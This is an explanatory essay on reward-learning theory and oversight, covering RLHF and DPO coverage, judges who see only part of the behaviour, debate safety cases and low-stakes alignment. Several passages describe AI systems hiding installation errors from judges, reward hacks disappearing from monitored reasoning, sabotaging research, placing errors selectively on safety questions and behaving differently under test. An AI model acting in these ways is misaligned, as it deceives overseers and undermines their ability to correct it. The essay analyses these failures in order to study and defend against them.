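A reward model can match every judgment in its training data and still rank a new answer wrongly. Suppose judges value the number of correct points in an answer, and the language model that wrote the training answers used 100 words for each point. A reward model that counts words then fits the comparisons as well as one that counts correct points.

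| Answer | Words | True reward (correct points) | Learned reward (words ÷ 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| One point, repeated | 800 | 1 | 8 |

If the old model never writes repetitive answers, comparisons between its answers can't reveal that the reward model scores repetition too highly. But reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, so the new model may learn to repeat itself.

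The average error can be small even if the data include some of these answers. If they make up 0.1% of the old model's output, the average squared error of the learned reward is 0.001 × 7² = 0.049. If the new model always repeats itself, the error grows 1,000-fold to 49 because the repetitive answer is 1,000 times more common, and the model loses 2 points per prompt compared with writing the long answer. In general, the squared error under the new policy is at most the coverage coefficient times the squared error on the old data.

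The most direct correction is to have judges compare the new model's answers. A few comparisons between the 300-word and 800-word answers would expose the mistake, although the next round of training might exploit another. Importance weighting can instead reweight the old comparisons to match the new model's answers, but it cannot help with answers the old model never wrote, and it lets a few rare comparisons dominate the fit.

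The same problem affects tests of reward models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks usually measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, on a stored set of answers. This figure may mislead if the policy's own answers differ from the stored ones.

Accuracy on the policy's own answers is not enough either. A reward model that scores a language model's three likely answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, but the differences are too small to drive learning. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores across the initial policy's answers. A 1,000-fold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also proved that training with a perfectly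 accurate reward model can be much slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that a reward model can work well for one language model but not for another. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward.

### Why offline methods need broader coverage

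Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on stored comparisons without a separate reward model, treating β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of answer y. Song and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF need different kinds of coverage, although several researchers had described the two as equivalent in theory because they start from the same objective.

Their argument uses an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and judges prefer A to B 60% of the time. With β = 1, a model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time fits the comparisons perfectly. So does a model that writes A 6% of the time, B 4% of the time and C 90% of the time, because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. The full objective gives the second model a score of minus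 infinity, because the KL penalty is infinite when a model writes an answer that the reference model never writes. But DPO does not sample from the model it is training, so its loss does not measure how often that model writes C.

Song and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if DPO learns the individual rewards of A and B almost exactly, not just the difference between them. With β = 0.1, a model whose implied rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low still writes C about 9.5% of the time.

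RLHF samples answers from the current model, so the penalty applies as soon as the model starts to write C. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most 2R. A policy that maximizes the objective therefore has a penalty of at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The data need to cover only policies within that distance.

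For both methods, Song and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times

C √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. For DPO, C must be large enough that the reference model writes every possible answer with probability at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten pieces, so C is at least 10⁴⁷. For RLHF, C is the largest factor by which any policy within the allowed distance can make an answer more common. This is never larger than DPO's C, but the one-in-a-million answer shows that it can still be very large. The theorem explains why sampling from the current model helps, but the resulting bound may be far too loose to certify a real system.

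Sampling also does not correct the reward model. In Song and colleagues' analysis, RLHF learns its reward from a fixed set of comparisons. It uses newly sampled answers to help measure how far the policy has moved, but no person judges them. If the reward model scores answers by word count, RLHF will reward the 800-word answer too, unless the penalty outweighs the gain.

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds the KL penalty to DPO, computing it from unjudged answers by the current model. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from about 69 to 49. It still had a lower win rate than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model.

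Shared features can sometimes make up for answers missing from the data. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If judges prefer the second to the first, a linear model scores the third higher still, even if nobody has judged it. This ranking is correct if the true reward is also linear in those features. The reward model that counted words extrapolated to the 800-word answer in the same way, but incorrectly.

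### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers can improve coverage by choosing which answers to compare. Zhu and colleagues suggest pairs that differ in ways that past pairs rarely did. In the example with sources, a pair that differs only in citing a source scores 1/√0.01 = 10 on their measure, while a pair that differs by the same amount in a feature that varies in every comparison scores 1, so the developers should choose the first pair. Because they choose before anyone gives a verdict, the choice does not distort the results the way keeping only unanimous verdicts does. Comparing unfamiliar answers is also usually safer than letting a robot try an unfamiliar action, because a judge can read a bad answer without anyone acting on it.

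This reasoning is harder to apply to neural networks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear reward models leaves some error even with infinite data. They derive a bound that goes to zero as the data grows, and propose an algorithm that alternates between fitting the reward model and using its current parameters to choose which comparisons to collect next.

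Their bound requires that any small change to the reward model's parameters, alone or in combination, alter the predicted difference in reward for at least one comparison. This is impossible if the model has more trainable parameters than there are comparisons. For a network with billions of parameters, the bound can therefore apply only if the developers train a small part of it, such as the last layer.

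### Judges who see only part of the behaviour

In a monitored MDP, an unseen reward is missing from the data, but a human judge who sees only part of what a model did will usually give a verdict anyway, guessing about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF learns from such verdicts.

In one example, an AI assistant tries to install software, and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can either run the installation normally, which logs any error, or use a command that hides errors. If the log shows no output, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

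These figures are simpler than theirs. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −0.5, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because the user does not know about it. If the judge sees a silent log and assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the judge values that log at −p.

| Assistant's choice | True average reward | Apparent reward, trusting judge (p = 0.1) | Apparent reward, suspicious judge (p = 0.9) |
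|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Install, errors visible | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

With a trusting judge, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. The switch to hiding them comes at p = 0.5. More comparisons make the learned reward a more accurate record of the judge's mistaken impression. Lang and colleagues proved that, with infinite data, the optimal policy under RLHF is the one that looks best to the judge, provided that what the judge sees is a fixed function of what happened.

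This result is called deceptive inflation: a policy looks better to judges than the truly best policy does, and judges overestimate it more than they overestimate the best one. Suspicion can lead to another problem, overjustification, in which a policy earns less true reward but judges underestimate it less. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the judge suspects that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print a long log that the judge would rather not read.

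Their main theorem is that if the policy that maximizes RLHF's objective is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximize that objective, then RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same applies to DPO, because it also learns from the judge's impressions.

A judge's suspicion may also change with experience. If p rises when judges discover hidden errors and falls once errors are visible, retraining could alternate between the two behaviours indefinitely, like the robot whose supervisor overcorrected its speed.

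If developers know exactly what the judge believes in each case, they can credit each verdict to the behaviour the judge had in mind. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected version found the optimal policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the data did not determine the right answer.

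Even with infinite data and a perfect model of the judge, the judge's feedback leaves some rewards undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose the judge considers both cases equally likely and values a successful log at 1. The judge's verdicts then fit a reward of 1 for each case, but they fit equally well with a reward of 11 for success with the command and −9 for success without it. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it consists of every change in rewards that averages to zero under each of the judge's beliefs.

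Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more practical way to represent those beliefs. People rarely imagine a complete sequence of events, so they describe a belief as a list of features that the judge thinks are present, each with a strength. Their example is an earlier experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. Some judges thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If developers knew about this mistake, they could treat the reward as approval of grasping.

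In this framework, the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough to separate the features that matter. For example, if the judge sometimes believes that the hand is near the ball without holding it, the verdicts can reveal the separate values of being near the ball and holding it. If the judge always believes that both are true or neither is, the verdicts reveal only the combined value.

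Developers are unlikely to know a judge's exact features. Lang and Forré therefore allow a broader belief model, as long as it can represent every combination of values and verdicts that the true one can. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts that people use. They did not test this theoretical proposal with human judges.

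### When a penalty reaches the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, earning a high score through a shortcut that the grader should not have rewarded. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect using a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main findings.

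Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure measures the model's vocabulary, so it may overstate the fall in openly acknowledged hacks. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. In that case, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still acknowledged most of its hacks, but a monitor that relied on its reasoning would have missed about four times as many as before.

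Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run, although it comes from a single comparison.

In this incident, as in Lang and colleagues' installation example, a model can avoid a penalty either by behaving better or by removing the visible sign of bad behaviour, and the feedback does not distinguish between the two. Training can therefore make a model's reasoning less informative without making its behaviour safer, which is a problem for any safety case that relies on reading that reasoning. The figures do not show that the model intended to deceive anyone, since training may just have made certain words less likely.

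The figures also do not show that a convergence theorem failed. The theorems for tables and linear reward models do not cover large language models, and a trend over one run does not show where training would settle. The run may have been moving towards the best policy for the reward it received, which included a penalty for writing about shortcuts. A proof that training converges to that policy would not have made the reasoning more reliable.

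## Safety arguments that depend on convergence

Convergence makes a system safer only if training converges to safe behaviour. Some researchers therefore try to show both that honest behaviour earns the most reward and that training will find it. They often assume the second claim, and human oversight can produce data that violate this assumption.

### The debate safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They assume the agent is slightly better than people at this work, and ask how the company could show that the agent will not sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

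The safety argument relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question. A human, or a model that imitates human judgement, decides the outcome, which determines the reward. After training, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims.

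| Claim | Proposed evidence | Gap that Buhl and colleagues admit |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy | A proof that suitable debaters exist; rewards that have stopped rising; evidence that no highly rewarded strategy remains untried | Nobody knows how to get robust evidence about untried strategies |
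| Near that equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a share ε′ of questions | A proof about the debate rules; trials of human judges | Judges may share biases; small errors in parts of an argument may change its conclusion |
| During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | Continued training on debates about every answer and action | This does not work where a few errors can do great harm |
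| An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | A more capable agent might need fewer, or coordinate across resets |

Buhl and colleagues state these assumptions openly and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The first claim contains the convergence assumption. Rewards that have stopped rising show at most that training has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help. A very different strategy might still earn more. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm can find equilibria efficiently when a table lists every strategy, but note that debate between neural networks is not such a game. A model might also withhold exploration during training, as UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns. (AISI is the AI Security Institute,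 a British government body where Buhl and colleagues worked.)

### How close to equilibrium training must get

Older forms of debate have a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, and so loses.

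*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed different rules. A prover splits the question into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks one claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further, until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither player can tell which, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false, and the prover gains little by challenging any of them.

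The protocol needs arguments to be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. In their example, the conclusion about a drug depends on what the majority of studies find. Two thirds find that it works, and ρ is 4.

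Suppose debates have up to d levels of splitting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the prover answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium where neither side could improve its payoff by as much as

ε/ρ^(d+1)

The proof also requires that the prover can answer all the smaller claims and that its arguments are stable. Each condition must hold on all but the same tiny share of questions.

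With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if neither debater could gain more than about 2.4 millionths by changing strategy. This is a strict condition, since the reward in the final round can be as large as 1. Training might produce accurate answers without meeting it, but the theorem would not guarantee them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the prover's average payoff to see whether training has succeeded. In this example, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes their bound on the payoff by 2.4 millionths. If payoffs from single debates have a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the average to that precision takes about 40 billion debates. With one level of splitting, it takes about 640,000 debates.

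The theorem describes what happens at equilibrium but does not prove that training neural networks will reach one. According to the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three authors found and fixed the error. Stability still limits how useful the protocol is, but an honest estimator can win against a false argument without stability.

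### How oversight could undermine the debate case

Continued training during deployment works as intended only if the debates cover all the agent's answers and actions. If developers stop suspicious runs and delete them, the retraining data will lack the behaviour that most needs correcting, and the measured error rate will fall even if the agent has not improved.

Letting the agent decline to answer has a similar effect. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that this can reduce risk but also removes the model's responses to difficult inputs from training. Suppose an agent declines the 100 hardest of 1,000 questions and gets 9 of the other 900 wrong, for an error rate of 1%. If a later version answers all 1,000 and gets 30 of the hard ones wrong in addition to the same 9, its error rate is 3.9%.

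The safety argument also depends on the judges. If developers train the simulated judge only on verdicts from debates that people found easy to decide, its accuracy on those debates is weak evidence of its accuracy on others. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out over training, but not systematic ones. If the mistakes are systematic, more training would bring the agent closer to whatever the judges mistakenly reward, as in the preference-training results.

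### Low-stakes alignment

The last two claims in the safety case use an idea from *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. If the world changes and the system starts making mistakes, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before the losses add up.

Christiano compares the system's decisions with those of an aligned system, one that acts as its designers intend. He measures each decision by the difference it makes if an aligned system takes over immediately afterwards. These differences add up to the total gap between the two systems, so each decision can be judged separately.

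Let m be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay in decisions before new data can affect the system, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss to the order of

m k √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Christiano's argument assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so that each option's value is well defined, and that the training signal is an unbiased estimate of that value. The bound also requires a convex loss function, which neural networks do not have. Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly when the aligned model is easy for training to find.

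Debate provides an imperfect training signal, so Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a term, m ε′ T, for the errors that remain at equilibrium. The table omits constant factors and uses m = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01.

| Decisions | Loss while adapting | Loss from remaining errors | Total loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

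The loss per decision approaches 0.01 and stays there however long the system runs. Biased oversight also causes a lasting loss. If reviewers' mistakes lead the system to choose options that are 0.02 worse on average, more of the same feedback will not remove that loss.

These averages do not rule out a catastrophe. Over a million decisions, the bound in the table allows a total loss of 20,000, which could come from 20,000 decisions that each lose 1 or from a single decision that loses 20,000. Only the assumption that m is 1 excludes the single large loss. If one decision could lose 20,000, m would be 20,000 and the bound would rise to 400 million, which is too large to be useful for a deployment worth a million in total.

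A low error rate doesn't solve this problem. If a system makes one error in 10,000 decisions, independently and at random, the chance of at least one error in 100,000 decisions is about 99.995%. To keep that chance below 1%, the error rate must be below about one in 10 million.

The low-stakes condition is therefore a claim about the environment, and developers have to establish it separately. It rules out traps, which the mentor guarantees are meant to handle. It also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process. An error that disables retraining is serious even if it does no other damage, because later errors go uncorrected. Safe interruptibility doesn't prevent such an error, since it gives the agent no reason to protect the mechanism that corrects its behavior.

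Christiano thinks low-stakes settings can still be harmful. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, conditions can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none alarming on its own. In that case the training signal has failed, even though each decision had low stakes.

### When the remaining errors are not random

In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team described the debate safety case as part of a wider programme that aims for asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team plans to combine these proofs with evidence that real training converges, but said it was far from being able to build a safety case this way.

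Such a guarantee would typically allow a small share ε of failures. According to the agenda, standard learning theory treats those failures as random draws from the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 1% wrong. Twenty of the questions concern whether a new system is safe to release. If the 100 errors fall at random, there is about an 82% chance that all 20 safety answers are right. If the model chooses which questions to get wrong, all 20 can be wrong. A random check of 500 answers would find about five errors in either case. Reviewers would need to check the 20 safety answers separately to tell the two cases apart.

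The same problem affects the fourth claim in the debate case. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, with an average error rate of 0.1%. That averages ten errors per run, which may be too few for sabotage. But all 10,000 errors could fall in one run, making every action in it bad. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, and they reset the data centre to prevent coordination. Their argument still requires a limit on errors within each run, which an average across runs does not provide.

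Correct answers can still enable harm. AISI's work on reinforcement learning describes tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as writing code, where a misaligned model could repeatedly choose solutions that create openings for later misuse. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) similarly argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not make everything a debater communicates safe.

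### Regret bounds as safety evidence

Proponents of research on the theory of reward learning make a broader case for guarantees. They argue that tests show how a model behaves only in the situations tested. For very powerful systems, they want numerical limits on what can go wrong, based on assumptions that outsiders can check. These limits could be regret bounds, or generalization bounds, which cap how much worse a system does on new cases than on its training data.

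The focus here is on reward functions because imitation depends on what people already know how to do. A chess program trained only on human games may play slightly better than those humans by combining their best play, but it needs something like a reward to invent entirely new strategies. If future systems maximize learned rewards, developers will need to know how errors in those rewards affect behaviour.

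If the learned reward is never off by more than x for any state and action, the value of any policy is off by at most x/(1 − γ), the same limit as for drifting rewards. Because the learned reward can overrate one policy by this amount and underrate another by just as much, the policy it ranks highest is at most 2x/(1 − γ) worse than the best one. With x = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.

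The bound requires a limit on the error for every state and action, including any that an overseer always blocked. A small average error on the logged data is enough only if the data cover the behaviour of the policies being compared.

Much of this research concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from what they do. It needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour, and no such model is exactly right. The central question is whether a slightly wrong model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

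In the model behind MILE, people step in less often when the effort of intervening, c, is higher. If the robot's action is exactly as good as the supervisor's, a rested supervisor with c = 1 steps in 16% of the time, and a tired one with c = 2 only 2.3% of the time. A learner that assumes c is always 1 will infer from the tired supervisor's lower intervention rate that the robot's action is better than the supervisor's by 1. If the supervisor is tired mainly at night, the learner will overestimate how well the robot behaves at night.

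Proponents of these arguments state their assumptions explicitly so that others can audit them, but an explicit assumption can still be false. For example, a guarantee may require that the system can represent what its users believe and want. A system too limited to do this could still be capable enough to cause serious harm.

### Why convergence theorems might matter little

Critics of these arguments point out that practical training violates the theorems' conditions. A language model will never try every possible sequence of words once, let alone infinitely often. A robot that kept trying every action in every state would soon destroy itself. An agent that could change its own training might set its step size to zero. On this view, better proofs will not help, because the problem lies in the conditions the theorems require.

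Yet when engineers use reinforcement learning to reward an outcome, they usually get a system that produces it more often. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, because their conditions are sufficient for convergence but seldom necessary. In Nanda and Chen's simulation, for example, an ε-greedy agent converged although their proof did not cover it. If a method works without its theorem's conditions, finding another broken condition is weak evidence about whether the system is dangerous. Experiments on the actual system seem more informative.

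Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate safety case, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that decades of machine learning have taught developers that empirical methods work, and that AI companies do hardly any theory. Irving thinks the companies might be right to trust this experience, but wants others to pursue theory in case they are wrong.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose neural networks, since they have long been hard to use even on simpler software. They also criticize AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the argument for its safety. A convergence proof would likewise be only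 part of the argument for an AI system, alongside the choice of training data, the control of known hazards and monitoring after release.

### Why an idealized guarantee might still help

Defenders of theory can accept nearly all of this criticism. Resolution, a research organization whose founders include Irving and other former AISI researchers, acknowledged in 2026 that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove results under explicit assumptions about training, rather than asymptotic guarantees for neural networks, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never hold exactly.

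On this view, developers can use a theorem to decide what to measure. They might otherwise track only how often debaters reach the right answer. The debate theorem gives them reason to also check whether small doubts change conclusions, whether the debaters can answer the smaller claims, and how much either debater could gain from a new strategy.

Past success is also weaker evidence when the situation changes. Irving argues that nearly all experience with AI training comes from systems whose work people can check. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was much weaker than today's models, and better models may generalize better, but Irving considers that too uncertain to rely on.

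The obfuscated arguments problem offers some support to both sides. Beth Barnes and colleagues discovered it in experiments with human debaters, after finding and fixing several other flaws in the rules. Theorists had not predicted it, but they could then explain why it should affect many kinds of oversight and design a protocol to counter it. Proofs need checking too, since an error was later found in that protocol's main theorem.

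There is a fairly strong case for using theorems as a guide when oversight shapes the data. The coverage condition correctly identifies the risk for agents trained under a shield that someone later removes, and the rule against dropping transitions because of their outcomes explains why deleting interrupted episodes can cause more interruptions. But these examples are small and controlled, and they do not show that a guarantee for an idealized learner reliably limits the errors of a large language model.

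### Evidence that could decide between them

If the theorems are a useful guide, their conditions should predict where real systems fail. Developers could test this by logging every intervention, including the action the agent proposed, the action taken and the reason for the change. They could then list the situations in which the overseer left too little data, and run the agent in a simulator without the overseer to see whether it fails in them.

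Suppose evaluators predict in advance that 10% of the test situations fall in gaps in the training data, and the agent then fails 200 times. If gaps don't matter, about 20 of those failures should occur in the flagged situations. If 120 do, the failure rate there is 13.5 times the rate elsewhere, which supports the theory that gaps cause failures. But overseers intervene more often in difficult situations, so difficulty could also explain this result. A better experiment would train several copies of the agent and choose at random which situations the overseer blocks for each copy.

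Random audits can test whether the training signal is unbiased. Reviewers would select outputs at random before seeing them, judge them carefully, and compare the results with the feedback used in training. If training feedback suggests an error rate of 2% and an audit of 1,000 outputs finds 6%, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the audit's standard error is about 0.75 percentage points. If the two rates agree across many kinds of task, there is less reason to worry about biased feedback.

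Audits are less useful for rare disasters. If 3,000 random checks find no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million checks with no failures. Both results apply only while the system faces the same kinds of cases and behaves the same way. A model that acts differently when it detects a test could pass an audit or a trial without oversight and still fail in use.

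The disagreement about more capable systems is harder to settle because an audit needs a judge who can recognize mistakes. UK AISI's alignment team suggests a partial solution called sandwiching, in which a person works with a model on a task and researchers compare the results with those of someone with more expertise. Researchers could widen the gap between the judge and the model to see whether oversight keeps working or fails as theory predicts, for example through long arguments whose flaws nobody can locate. Current models may not be good enough debaters for this test. Irving said in the June 2026 interview that their accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds of argument, whereas people can debate a question for hours.
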